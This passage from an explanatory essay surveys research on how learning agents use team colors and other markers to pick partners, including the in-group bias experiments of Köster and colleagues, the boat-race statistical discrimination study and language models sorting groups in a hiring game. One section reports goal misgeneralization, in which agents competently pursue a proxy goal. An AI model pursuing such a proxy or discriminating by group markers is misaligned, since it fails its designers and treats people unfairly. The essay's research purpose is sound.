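The first term covers players whose color is right and who have at least one correct cue. The second covers players whose color is wrong and whose cues are all correct. Learning to use the cues adds only 1.8 percentage points, even though the color is wrong for one player in twenty. If the color is always right, learning to use them adds nothing.

A neural network doesn't carry out this calculation, and a trained agent may give color more or less weight than its reliability justifies. The calculation is a useful standard for judging agents trained with a color that is only partly reliable.

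### How does an agent see which team a player is on?

The word "color" can be misleading, because a person watching a game may see red and blue figures while the agent receives a list of numbers that doesn't include color.

Some agents see colors. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag from 84-by-84-pixel images. The indoor maps had a red base and a blue base, and each player's screen showed which team it was on. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent games, includes a paintball game in which tiles turn red when only the red team can score and blue when only the blue team can.

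In the capture-the-flag game in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), players paint the floor in their team's color, and opponents can't cross those areas until they repaint them. Because the rules tie movement to color, changing a player's color might change where it can go as well as how others see it. An experimenter would need to separate the two effects.

Other games sort players into teammates and opponents before the agent sees them. *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform for simulating very large numbers of agents and demonstrated it with a battle between two armies. In the current version of that game, the agents have names such as "red_0" and "blue_0" but don't see either color, according to the game's documentation (Farama Foundation, *Battle*). Each agent receives a 13-by-13 map of its surroundings in five layers, or *channels*. One channel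 shows obstacles, two show the position and health of players on "my team", and two show the same for the "other team".

Battle is also an exception to the usual team reward, because an agent gets no direct share of its teammates' rewards. It earns 5 points for killing an opponent and 0.2 for hitting one, and loses 0.1 for every attack. The game doesn't register attacks on teammates, so an agent's team determines which agents it can earn points by attacking. In a related game, described in the Farama Foundation's *Combined Arms*, agents can hurt their teammates but earn no reward for it.

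The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used set of battles from a strategy video game, gives each agent a long list of numbers. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the list as fixed in size, with information about allies and enemies ordered by unit number. A unit's place in the list thus identifies its team, as a color would. The actions also depend on team. In *Intrinsic Action Tendency Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each attack action targets a particular enemy, so an agent has no command for attacking an ally.

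These battles also give an agent less information about how enemies behave than about how allies do. According to *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), agents can see the last actions of nearby allies, but for enemies they see only features such as distance, health and unit type. An agent can still infer something from how an enemy moves, but it can't compare the two groups using the same information.

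In Pommerman, each agent's observation has one field for its teammate's number and another for its enemies' numbers. An agent could learn to cooperate with whichever player is listed in the teammate field. If its teammate had the same number throughout training, it could instead learn to cooperate with that number.

A player's team can also predict its behavior when different programs control the two teams. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) describes a football simulator in which, by default, one hand-written program controls the opponents and another controls the teammates that the learning agent is not controlling. The agent gets +1 when its team scores and −1 when it concedes. The two teams differ in their observation channel, their style of play and their effect on the reward.

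### Why "red" and "same color as me" are different rules

If an agent is red in every training game, the rules "help red players" and "help players of my own color" lead to the same actions. If the agent is then moved to the blue team, it will help its opponents if it learned the first rule and its new teammates if it learned the second. The second rule is a little more complicated because the agent has to compare a partner's color with its own.

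Jaderberg and colleagues assigned their agents to red or blue at random before each game. An agent that always helped red would do well in about half of its games and badly in the rest, so training favors a rule that takes the agent's own team into account. The researchers also drew the players in each game from a population of 30 agents, so the same agent could be a teammate in one game and an opponent in the next. An agent could therefore learn little about which side a player was on from that player's general style.

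Random assignment still leaves team confounded with helpfulness, because in every game the agent's teammates gained from its success and its opponents lost. Jaderberg and colleagues found a single unit in the network that was active exactly when the agent's teammate held the flag. This shows that the network tracked the teammate, but not whether it identified the teammate by a team marking, by behavior or by something else.

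With channels such as MAgent's "my team", an agent doesn't need to compare its own color with another player's. It can't learn "help red" from these channels, because the same channel shows red players to a red agent and blue players to a blue one. But MAgent also offers a view of the whole map, with fixed channels for "team_0" and "team_1". An agent that used this view and always played for team 0 could learn a rule about team 0 instead of a rule about its own team.

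The football simulator has a similar ambiguity. In the version documented in EnvPool's *Google Research Football*, the controlled player is on the left team and the reward depends on the left team's goals minus the right team's, so "left" and "my team" refer to the same team throughout training.

In *Self-Play*, a discussion on the Unity game engine's forum, MidnightGameDeveloper (2020) asked how agents identify their teammates when the team in training keeps changing. A Unity employee answered that the network doesn't receive the team's number by default. He advised giving each team a tag and changing the order of the tags to suit each agent, so that its own team's tag always comes in the same place.

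Repainting figures on the screen won't change the behavior of an agent that reads team membership from a "my team" channel. To test that agent, a researcher has to change which channel a partner appears in.

### The general problem

Cooperation based on a marker can be a case of *shortcut learning*, which Geirhos and colleagues described in 2020. A network learns a rule that works on its training data but not in the situations its designers care about. When an agent acts as if it had learned the wrong goal, researchers call it *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that was merely correlated with the intended goal in training.

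*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic 2022 demonstration in which Langosco and colleagues altered several video games so that the intended goal and a substitute, or *proxy*, required the same behavior throughout training. When the two goals later required different behavior, the agents competently pursued the proxy. In one of the games, CoinRun, making the goals conflict in 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent this.

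Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked what happens when such conflicts occur only rarely. In one of their tasks, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" are almost equally good rules. Suppose that scores in each maze lie between 0 and 1, and that the two goals conflict in a share α of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training stops once the average is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, training can produce a mouse that ignores the cheese.

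The theorem shows only that this can happen. The same reasoning applies to the color that was right 95% of the time. Using behavior as well as color raised the score by 1.8 percentage points in that case, so training that stops within 2 points of the best score could leave an agent that uses color alone.

Experiments show that this happens in practice, at least in small mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training mazes with conflicting goals from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents kept pursuing the proxy in two of the three tasks until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough to teach them to go for the cheese. These thresholds come from solitary agents in mazes, so a designer can't use them to work out how many helpful blue players a team game needs, but they do show that a few counterexamples may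 not be enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that look for mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train it on those more often. In the corner task, all these methods worked when only 1% of the original mazes had conflicting goals. But in a more complicated task with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score badly.

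These methods need situations in which the two rules lead to different rewards. An ordinary team game has none, because helping a blue player loses the red team points even if that player has been helpful. More training on the same game therefore can't teach the agent to judge partners by their behavior. The designers would have to add the obstructive red players and helpful blue players that were missing from training, and change the reward so that the agent gets more for telling them apart.

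## Do agents prefer their own color when color predicts nothing?

Even when color predicts nothing about a partner, an agent might come to prefer the color it has had more practice with. Raphael Köster of Google DeepMind and three colleagues tested this in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2025. The agents were "tabula rasa", or blank slates, because their networks started with random settings, so any preference for a color had to come from training.

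### A game in which the players' color doesn't matter

Köster and colleagues trained eight red agents and eight blue ones, each with its own neural network. Eight play at a time in a two-dimensional world scattered with red, green and blue resources. Each agent sees an 88-by-88-pixel image of the area around it. It collects resources by walking over them, and once it has one, it wears a headband that shows it is ready to interact. Agents interact by firing a short-range beam at another agent that is ready. Both then earn a reward, freeze for 16 frames, disappear for 50 and start again.

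The reward depends on how well two players' collections match. For each resource, the game multiplies one player's amount by the other's, then adds up the results. If both players have four green resources, they earn 4 × 4 = 16 units. If one has four green and the other has three green and one blue, they earn 4 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 12. If one has four green and the other has four blue, they earn nothing. Players therefore earn more when everyone collects the same resource, but their own colors don't affect the reward. There are no teams, and each agent learns from its own reward.

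The researchers varied how much contact the agents had with each color. Each agent divided its time between two copies of the game, called servers. On one server, all eight players had the same color. On the other, the researchers set the ratio of colors for each training run, from 8:0, where the colors never met, to 4:4. Either color could be in the majority.

The table shows how much contact each ratio allows, calculated by assuming that an agent plays half its games on each server and meets other players at random.

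| Ratio on the mixed server | Other-color players among those an agent meets there | Across both servers |
|---|---|---|
| 8:0 | 0% | 0% |
| 7:1 | 25% | 13% |
| 6:2 | 43% | 21% |
| 5:3 | 54% | 27% |
| 4:4 | 57% | 29% |

Even at 4:4, an agent has more than twice as much contact with its own color as with the other.

### Choosing between two partners

The researchers first counted who interacted with whom during training. They ran the 6:2 setting five times and corrected the counts for how often each kind of interaction would happen by chance. Agents interacted more within their own color than across colors, both in the majority (t(4) = 13.7) and in the minority (t(4) = 12.1). If color made no difference, results this extreme would occur less than one time in a thousand.

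An interaction involves two players, so these counts can't show which of them sought it out. The researchers therefore added a separate test, or *probe*. At intervals during training, they copied an agent, switched off the copy's learning and put it in a small world with two partners, one red and one blue. Both partners wore the headband, and neither could move or act. The test ended when the copy interacted with one of them or after 1,000 steps. The researchers randomized the partners' positions, so a consistent preference had to come from color.

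Both red and blue agents tended to choose the partner of their own color. The researchers scored this bias from 0 (no preference) to 0.5 (always the agent's own color). It was largest among agents that had never met the other color, and smaller when the mixed server included more other-color players (F(4,50) = 600.3). *F* compares the differences between conditions with the differences among agents in the same condition, so a value this large means that the mixing ratio mattered far more than differences between individual agents.

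The bias also faded over training in every condition where agents of different colors met, although the agents took longer to lose it than to acquire it. In people, it can be more persistent. *Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms* describes a game in which people could give up a move to zap another player. They kept zapping out-group players more often, regardless of how those players behaved, partly because they were more willing to zap them from the start.

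The F values somewhat overstate the evidence because they were calculated as if the 60 agents were independent. The agents came from only five training runs, one for each ratio, and agents in the same run had learned by playing with each other. The counts from the 6:2 setting avoid this problem because they compare five separate runs.

### Similar colors, walls and forced meetings

If agents use color to tell the groups apart, making the colors more alike should reduce the bias. The researchers replaced the red and blue with two pairs of purples, the second pair closer in color than the first. As the colors became more alike, the bias shrank and the effect of the mixing ratio also changed (F(4,50) = 59.96). *Increased complexity of social category markers leads to diverse rule-based categorizations* (2025) reports a partial parallel in humans. More complex color markers reduced bias between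 groups, but some people singled out the players whose color was least like their own, and others singled out those with intermediate colors.

In another version, a wall separated agents of different colors. Agents could see over it but couldn't interact across it, and their bias was very high. Köster and colleagues conclude that seeing the other group isn't enough to remove the bias and that agents need rewarding interactions with that group.

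These agents' preference depends on how often interacting with a color has led to reward, so "familiarity" here means more than exposure. The researchers compare their findings with the *mere exposure effect*, in which people come to like a symbol or nonsense word more just because they have seen it more often. But the agents behind the wall saw the other color repeatedly and still avoided it in the probe.

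The wall also made color informative. Every blue player that a red agent saw in training was out of reach, so ignoring blue players worked perfectly. It became a mistake only in the probe, where the wall was gone. The wall result therefore shows agents applying a rule they learned in training to a new situation, whereas in the open game color predicted nothing.

The opposite layout divided the world into eight small cells. Seven of them each had starting places for one red and one blue agent, so an agent usually had to interact with the other color to get a reward. The bias disappeared, except at 8:0, where the colors still never met. As in the open game, agents lost their bias when they had enough rewarding contact with the other color.

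### Telling individuals apart

An agent that has a bad experience with one blue player could learn to avoid that player or to avoid blue players in general. To find out which, Köster and colleagues gave every agent one distinctive pixel and made one agent of each color a worse partner. Interacting with a worse partner froze both agents for longer, leaving them less time to earn. The researchers kept the mixed server at the 7:1 ratio and varied the length of the freeze from run to run.

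Agents then chose between the troublesome individual and a plain figure of the same color. They learned to avoid the troublesome individual in both groups when the freeze was long and in neither when it was short. At intermediate lengths, they were better at avoiding it in their own group than in the other. Darkening the distinctive pixel made the task harder, so agents needed a longer freeze to learn the difference.

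Unequal practice is a plausible reason. At 7:1, if agents meet at random, each one meets a particular agent of its own color about eight times as often as a particular agent of the other color. *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (Gelpí, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a trading game. A learning "market" had to predict what each agent would sell from a code that identified the agent but was unrelated to its skill. Its predictions eventually matched the agents' skills 95% of the time, but this took longer in larger populations.

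Köster and colleagues also found that color bias was larger in runs where agents were much better at picking out the bad partner in their own group than in the other. The correlation was r = 0.63 with the brighter pixel (P = 0.021) and r = 0.58 with the darker one (P = 0.038). They suggest that when agents can't recognize the bad individual, they may hold its behavior against its whole group.

These correlations are weak evidence for that explanation, because each comes from only 13 runs. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.88 for the first and 0.04 to 0.86 for the second. The runs also differed in how long the bad partner's freeze lasted, which could have affected both measures. Causation could also run the other way, since agents that avoid the other color get less practice telling its members apart.

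### From unequal practice to a preference

A simple learning rule shows how a bias can appear and then fade without any motive to favor a group. Suppose an agent keeps an estimate V of how rewarding it is to interact with a red player, and another for a blue player. Both start at 0. After each interaction, the agent moves the relevant estimate 5% of the way toward the reward it received:

V ← V + 0.05 × (reward − V)

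If every interaction gives a reward of 1, then after n interactions the estimate is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Now suppose that a red agent has four interactions with red players for every one with a blue player:

| Interactions with red, blue | Estimate for red | Estimate for blue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 80, 20 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 400, 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Red and blue players are equally rewarding throughout, but the agent learns this about red players sooner. If it approaches whichever color it estimates to be more rewarding, it prefers red at first, and the preference fades once it has had enough practice with blue. If it never interacts with a blue player, its estimate for blue stays at 0 and the gap between the two estimates never closes. The gap is smaller if the two colors look alike, because some of what the agent learns about one also applies to the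 other.

The actual agents learned in a more complicated way, because their networks turned images directly into actions and each choice affected what they experienced next. An agent that prefers red gets more practice with red players and less with blue ones, which slows the correction. The example also gives the agent separate estimates for red and blue from the start, whereas the real networks had to learn from pixels that the colors differed.

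An agent with no color preference can still interact mostly with its own color because of other agents' choices. The researchers trained some agents only on a 4:4 server, which gave them equal experience of both colors, then put two red and two blue ones in a game with four agents trained in the 6:2 setting. The agents with balanced experience interacted more with their own color. Biased red agents are more likely than biased blue agents to choose an unbiased red agent as a partner, so the unbiased agent ends up mostly with red partners. If it were still learning, this would give it the same unequal experience that produced the bias in the others.

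The same choices could also have come from different collecting habits. If red agents usually collected green resources and blue agents usually collected blue ones, each agent would earn more with its own color, and preferring it would be sensible. Köster and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only one kind of resource in each game, which ruled out such differences. They argue that any bias remaining in this version must come from familiarity. The results are in a supplement rather than the main article, although this version is the most direct check on the claim that color predicted nothing.

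### Is this in-group favoritism?

Tajfel's boys had no more experience of the Klee group than of the Kandinsky group, because both groups were only minutes old. Unequal experience therefore can't directly explain why the boys favored a label they had just received. The red agents had played thousands of games with other red agents, and this shared history and contact meant they weren't a minimal group by the definition used so far.

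Köster and colleagues propose that people may apply what they have learned from other groups to a new label. The experiment didn't test this. A test would have to give trained agents a new, arbitrary label and see whether they favored others who shared it.

It's also unclear whether the agents preferred their own color or just the color they knew best. A red agent was always red and met mostly red players, so its choices fit both explanations. A red agent trained among blue ones should choose blue if it prefers the familiar color and red if it prefers its own.

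The experiment is also limited as a model of favoritism between teams because the agents never shared a reward with others of their color. The results therefore don't show how familiarity would combine with a real interest in a teammate's success. Köster and colleagues left out that interest deliberately. They argue that if bias earns an agent nothing extra, then it shows that ordinary learning can produce in-group behavior without a drive to favor one's group. They think innate motives probably also contribute to favoritism in humans.

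The probe also doesn't show that an agent would give anything up for a partner of its own color, because both partners it can choose will reward it. Köster and colleagues count a preference for approaching own-color partners as in-group bias. They expect the effects to be stronger where a bad encounter does direct harm, but they didn't test this.

In *Learning from financial rewards and punishments* (2025), paying people to approach out-group members reduced their bias in whom they approached, but their impressions of the two groups stayed as biased as before. The agents' bias may have disappeared more completely because the probe measured only approach.

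### Groups without a marker

Agents can also form groups when they have no colors. Gray, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *The Emergence of “Us and Them” in 80 Lines of Code*, simulated populations of identical agents playing a prisoner's dilemma. Every pair starts with a closeness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Closeness determines how likely two agents are to interact and how likely each is to cooperate.

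Two agents become closer if both cooperate and move apart if both defect. In one setting, mutual cooperation halves the gap between their closeness and 1, so a closeness of 0.70 becomes 0.85. Agents that have cooperated also compare their opinions of each other agent, and the one with the weaker opinion moves toward the other's view. These two rules represent *reciprocity* (returning good or bad treatment) and *transitivity* (coming to share a friend's likes and dislikes).

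In Gray and colleagues' simulations with 50 agents, completely distinct groups formed whenever both rules were active. Agents cooperated within their group and defected against outsiders, which raised their average payoff to 0.47, compared with 0.24 under reciprocity alone and 0 under neither rule. Preferring a group brought no such benefit in Köster and colleagues' game. But Gray and colleagues wrote the rules for liking and disliking into their agents, so their model shows what those rules lead to but doesn't show whether an agent would learn them.

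Labels don't necessarily matter in a model of this kind. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 agents that exchange opinions and learn whom to trust, each with an arbitrary label, A or B. Without any label bias, the agents still split into two camps, but the camps were unrelated to the labels. The camps matched the labels when the researchers made enough agents treat messages from their own group as more agreeable than they were. The unbiased agents had no way to use the labels, so the model can't show whether they would have learned to do so, as the agents in the color experiment did.

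Unequal contact can also produce in-group bias without a marker, provided that agents remember individuals. Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues, in *First Steps Toward a Swarm Robotics Model of Self-Domestication and Language Evolution*, simulated 50 robots that gathered resources for two nests. When robots met, they played a game of trying to agree on a word. They couldn't see which nest another robot came from, but each recorded its successes and failures with every other robot and became more willing to interact with those it had succeeded with. Robots from the same nest met more often and settled on a shared word sooner, so their willingness to interact with each other grew faster than their willingness to interact with robots from the other nest. Miletitch and Raviv (2026), in *Emergent in-group bias*, found that this kind of bias persisted across different memory sizes, group sizes and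 distributions of resources. Changing the color of one of these robots wouldn't change how the others treated it, because they recognize it as an individual.

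## What do agents learn when color partly predicts behavior?

Köster and colleagues' agents came to prefer a color that didn't predict a player's behavior. Relying on a color that partly predicts behavior is statistical discrimination, which the economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow both wrote about in 1972. Economists distinguish it from *taste-based* discrimination, in which an employer, for example, just likes one group better.

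The original models covered one-off decisions such as a job interview. But an employer who has watched someone work for a month no longer needs to guess from a résumé. An agent that learns from reward ought to similarly switch from judging by color to judging by behavior. *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does.

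### Eight races across a river

The game has six players, each purple or teal, who row back and forth across a river to collect apples. Each boat needs two rowers. Before each of the eight races, the players walk around on the bank and pair up, and once two of them have taken a boat, nobody else can get in. Anyone who doesn't get across in time is out for the rest of the game.

In the boat, a player can paddle or flail. Paddling works well only if both players do it, while flailing is slow but safe. In the public version of the game documented in meltingpot-pz's *Boat Race*, the boat moves one step when both players paddle in the same frame. A flailing stroke moves it one time in ten, and a player who paddles while the other flails loses half a point.

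These rules reproduce a *stag hunt*, a game in which two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting hare. It takes both of them to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 points to each hunter, a hare is worth 2, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Each hunter then does best by choosing whatever they expect the other to choose. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a hunter gains nothing by betraying a cooperative partner, so the main problem is finding one.

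Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained a *focal agent*, the one whose behavior they were testing, among a community of other agents. Half of the community always paddled (the cooperators) and half always flailed (the defectors). Half were purple and half were teal. The researchers trained separate focal agents at different levels of correlation between color and rowing style, up to a perfect match. In each game, the focal agent met five randomly chosen members of the community.

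Each player also wore a badge, a pattern of four dark or white pixels unique within that game. The badges changed from game to game, so an agent couldn't learn in advance that a certain badge meant a good rower. But within a game, it could remember who had paddled and look for that player's badge before the next race.

After a billion steps of training, the researchers stopped the agent's learning and put it in a new community where color was unrelated to rowing style. The agent had no information about this at the start, so going by color in the first race was reasonable. It then had seven more races in which to use what it had observed. Because each partner either always paddled or always flailed, watching one race closely gives better evidence of a partner's style than any color that is sometimes wrong.

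### Putting a number on reliance on color

To measure what an agent goes by, the researchers recorded how often it shared a boat with each of four kinds of partner. They combined these proportions into a *discrimination index*:

D = |P(purple, cooperator) − P(purple, defector)| + |P(teal, cooperator) − P(teal, defector)| − |P(purple, cooperator) − P(teal, cooperator)| − |P(purple, defector) − P(teal, defector)|

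The first two terms compare partners of the same color who row differently, so they are large when the agent chooses by behavior. The last two compare partners who row alike but differ in color, so they are large when it chooses by color. A negative index means color matters more than behavior.

Suppose an agent picks purple players 80% of the time, regardless of how they row. Its proportions are 0.4 for purple cooperators, 0.4 for purple defectors and 0.1 for each kind of teal player. The first two terms are 0 and the last two are 0.3 each, so D = −0.6. The table compares this agent with three others.

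| What the agent mostly picks | Purple cooperator | Purple defector | Teal cooperator | Teal defector | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple players | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Cooperators | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| Purple cooperators | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Defectors | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.6 |

The last two rows show two limits of the index. An agent with an index of 0 can still strongly favor purple if it favors cooperators just as much. Because the formula ignores the direction of each difference, an agent that seeks out defectors gets the same score as one that seeks out cooperators. To tell them apart, you also need to know how often the agent ends up with a cooperator.

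The index also does not depend on the focal agent's own color. A teal agent that learned to prefer purple partners would get the same negative score as a purple agent with that preference. The index therefore measures statistical discrimination, not in-group favoritism.

### Color still matters in the last race

An ideal player would have a negative index in the first race and a positive one in the last. Over 600 test games per agent, the agents' average index was still negative in the eighth race. They would have collected more apples by choosing later partners according to how they rowed.

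Agents trained with a perfect match between color and rowing style came close to the theoretical optimum for that training, which is to choose partners by color alone. So the agents could carry out a choice of partner once they had learned one, and weren't simply failing to reach the boats they wanted.

The more closely color matched behavior in training, the more the agents relied on color, and the relationship was roughly linear. This surprised the researchers, because a perfect reward maximizer should use even a weak correlation fully. If 60% of purple players paddle and 40% of teal players do, the best first choice is always a purple player, just as it would be if the figures were 90% and 10%. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the agents were hedging, because a random draw of five partners sometimes reverses a weak pattern.

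Memory made less difference than the researchers expected. The standard agent had a memory module that could carry information from one race to the next. Agents without one couldn't remember who had rowed well, and they discriminated most and earned least. But the agents with memory still chose mainly by color. An earlier version of the study, circulated in 2021, compared several network designs. Networks with memory also discriminated less in that version, but every design remained substantially biased.

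### Why didn't reward correct the habit?

Training rewards agents for collecting apples, and they collect more when they choose partners by behavior. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give two reasons why the agents didn't learn to do this.

One possible explanation is that the better strategy is hard to discover, because its steps bring no benefit until the agent can do all of them. During a race, the agent would have to watch the strokes in the other boats as well as its own and connect each style of rowing with a four-pixel badge. It would then have to remember the badges while it collected apples and find the right player on the bank.

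The other is that a preference for a color limits what the agent experiences later. Suppose that 80% of purple players paddle in training and 20% of teal players do. An agent that tries a teal partner at random gets a flailer four times out of five, so training discourages it from trying again. It then rarely rows with the teal players who do paddle, although they are as good as the purple players who paddle. The researchers compare this to confirmation bias.

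The second explanation is incomplete. In the same example, the agent also gets a flailer in one out of five races with purple partners, and despite its color preference, it could still have learned to leave that partner before the next race. To explain why it didn't, we also need the fact that behavior is hard to read and remember.

### A crown for good rowers

If behavior is hard to read, making it easier to see should help. The researchers changed some focal agents' view of the game so that a crown appeared on any player who had paddled for at least 75% of its strokes in the latest race. They call this a *perceptual intervention* because it changes what the agent sees but not the rules or rewards. A setting called β controlled how fast the crown faded.

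| β | When a perfect cooperator's crown disappears |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | Soon after the race ends |
| 0.005 | Halfway through the time for collecting apples |
| 0.002 | Halfway through the time for walking around before the next race |
| 0 | When the players commit to their next partners |

At the fastest setting, an agent has to remember the crown for a long time before it can use that information, whereas at β = 0 the crown stays visible while the agent looks for a partner.

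The longer the crown lasted, the less the agents relied on color in the last race and the more they earned. At β = 0, the average index in the last race became positive. This held at every level of training correlation except a perfect match, where the crown gave the agent no information beyond color. The crown had almost no effect on the first race, since nobody had earned one yet.

This result supports the idea that the main obstacle was reading behavior. The agents with crowns could also have settled on a color early and stopped exploring, but they learned to use the crowns, which were an obvious sign of good rowing.

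However, this doesn't show that the agents learned to judge others by their rowing. An agent can do well by walking toward crowns without connecting them to anyone's strokes. Its choices follow behavior because the crown does, so it would probably choose a flailer who wore the crown. The crown is still a marker, but it predicts behavior perfectly, while the marker it replaced did so poorly.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that designers could add such signals to a system already in use, which would be cheaper than retraining it. Their experiment doesn't test that, because the crown was present throughout training and the agents had a billion steps to learn what it meant. An agent that had never seen a crown would not know how to interpret it.

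### Awareness and stickiness

The researchers also built a mathematical model to work out which abilities an unbiased chooser needs. It describes an agent by three probabilities. *Awareness* (ω) is the chance that an agent looking for a new partner identifies a cooperator, regardless of color. *Stickiness* (s) is the chance that it manages to pair again with a partner who cooperated in the previous race. *Bias* (b) is the chance that it picks purple when it has no better basis for choosing.

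Let γ be the probability that the agent has a cooperative partner in one race. If half the players of each color cooperate, the probability in the next race is

γ′ = 1 − ½(1 − ω)(1 − sγ)

The agent gets a defector only if it doesn't stay with a good partner, doesn't identify a new one, and then guesses wrong by color, which happens in half of its guesses. With no awareness and a stickiness of one third, γ starts at 0.5 and levels off at 0.6, so a moderate ability to stay with good partners helps only a little. With an awareness of one half and no stickiness, γ rises to 0.75.

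The discrimination index responds differently. The table shows the index in the eighth race, calculated with the researchers' equations, for an agent that always picks purple when it has to guess.

| Awareness | Stickiness | Share of cooperative partners | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | nearly 100% | about 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | +0.5 |

An agent with perfect stickiness and no awareness does very well, but it never tries a teal player. It tries purple players until it finds a cooperator, then stays with that player. Even an agent with perfect awareness is less even-handed if it is also sticky, because it tries a purple player first, and half the time that player is a cooperator and the agent stays.

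The trained agents paired with their previous partner in about a third of races, versus one in five expected by chance. The researchers attribute the difference to players dropping out, which leaves fewer partners to choose from, and found no sign that agents preferred particular individuals. The crown hardly changed how often agents repeated a partner. Weak crowns also barely changed awareness, but stronger ones increased it sharply.

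The measured awareness doesn't quite match the ω in the equations. Measured awareness is the proportion of races in which the agent had a cooperative partner, so random choice gives 0.5. In the equations, an agent with ω = 0 also gets a cooperator half the time by chance, so its measured awareness would be 0.5, not 0. Treating the measured values as ω therefore makes the trained agents look more aware than they were.

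Agents with a weak crown or none scored below 0.5, which is worse than random choice, probably because cooperators had already paired up with each other and left mostly defectors. This is also a weakness of the index, since it records who ended up in a boat together, which depends on what the other players wanted. Köster and colleagues avoided the problem by offering their agents two partners who couldn't move.

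### Would it happen in other settings?

All the trained agents played the same game. The mathematical model applies to any repeated stag hunt of this kind, but it assumes awareness, so we can't use it to predict whether agents in another game would learn to read behavior. The partners were also unusually simple. If they sometimes paddled and sometimes flailed, behavior would be a less reliable guide and color would be relatively more useful.

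Because the crown was always accurate, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call its effect an upper limit on what such a signal can achieve. They warn that an inaccurate or manipulated signal could do harm, and note that real reputation systems on the internet can preserve biases. If customers rate one group unfairly, a crown based on their ratings would be biased against that group too.

An agent could instead learn to judge reputations for itself. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes COOPER, a method that does this. In one experiment, a COOPER agent joined a group whose members cooperated only with players of good enough reputation. The agent kept cooperating until its reputation met their standard and they cooperated in return. It then rated them more highly, which led them to cooperate with each other as well. This shows that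 learned reputations can spread cooperation, but not that agents would rely on them instead of a misleading color.

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, argued that people can form false stereotypes because their early choices limit their later experience, even when each choice is sensible at the time. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested language models on a hiring game from this line of research. The model fills 40 jobs in a fictional city, each time choosing among four applicants, one each from the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki groups. It isn't told that every applicant has the same 90% chance of success in every job.

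Wu and colleagues measured how strongly the models sorted groups into four types of job, on a scale from 0 (each group spread evenly) to 2 (each group confined to one type). Random hiring scores 0.25, because 40 hires never come out perfectly even. People scored 0.84, and the newest models in each family averaged 1.39. The jobs each group got varied from run to run, which suggests the models learned the pattern mostly from early successes rather than from the groups' names.

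Every choice in this game is equally good, so a player loses no points by sticking with what worked. The models' sorting was unfair but did not lower their scores, whereas relying on color did lower the boat-race agents' scores. When the researchers cut the success rate to 10%, which gives a player more reason to try other options, the models sorted less, but most still sorted more than random hiring would.

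Rewarding variety worked much better. Wu and colleagues added a bonus that shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same type of job, and almost every model then sorted groups into job types less than random hiring would. Asking the models to be fair had a weaker and less consistent effect. A similar bonus might help in the boat race, where the researchers changed what agents could see and remember but didn't reward them for trying partners of the other color.

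Giving more information about the applicants also helped, as the crown had. In a version about placing refugees in cities, adding each person's age and education reduced ethnic sorting by 0.70 on average, while adding hair color and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. This measure covers only ethnic group, so the models may have begun sorting people by age or education instead.

Language models can also choose partners by description. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), models selected a partner by the personality in its profile. Models with no assigned personality mostly chose conscientious partners, which seems to reflect a prediction about who will do good work. Models with an assigned personality chose partners like themselves less often than chance, so a preference for similar partners doesn't explain their choices.

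People also discriminate in ways that don't serve them well. *Discrimination Without Reason* (Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel, 2022) found that people gained less accuracy from using group information than a rational decision maker would. They trusted their own impressions of individuals too much and applied crude biases based on the contrast between groups. Helping them use the information better reduced discrimination without making their judgments less accurate. The outcome resembles that of the crown, but the boat-race agents erred differently, by making too little use of what they saw individuals do.

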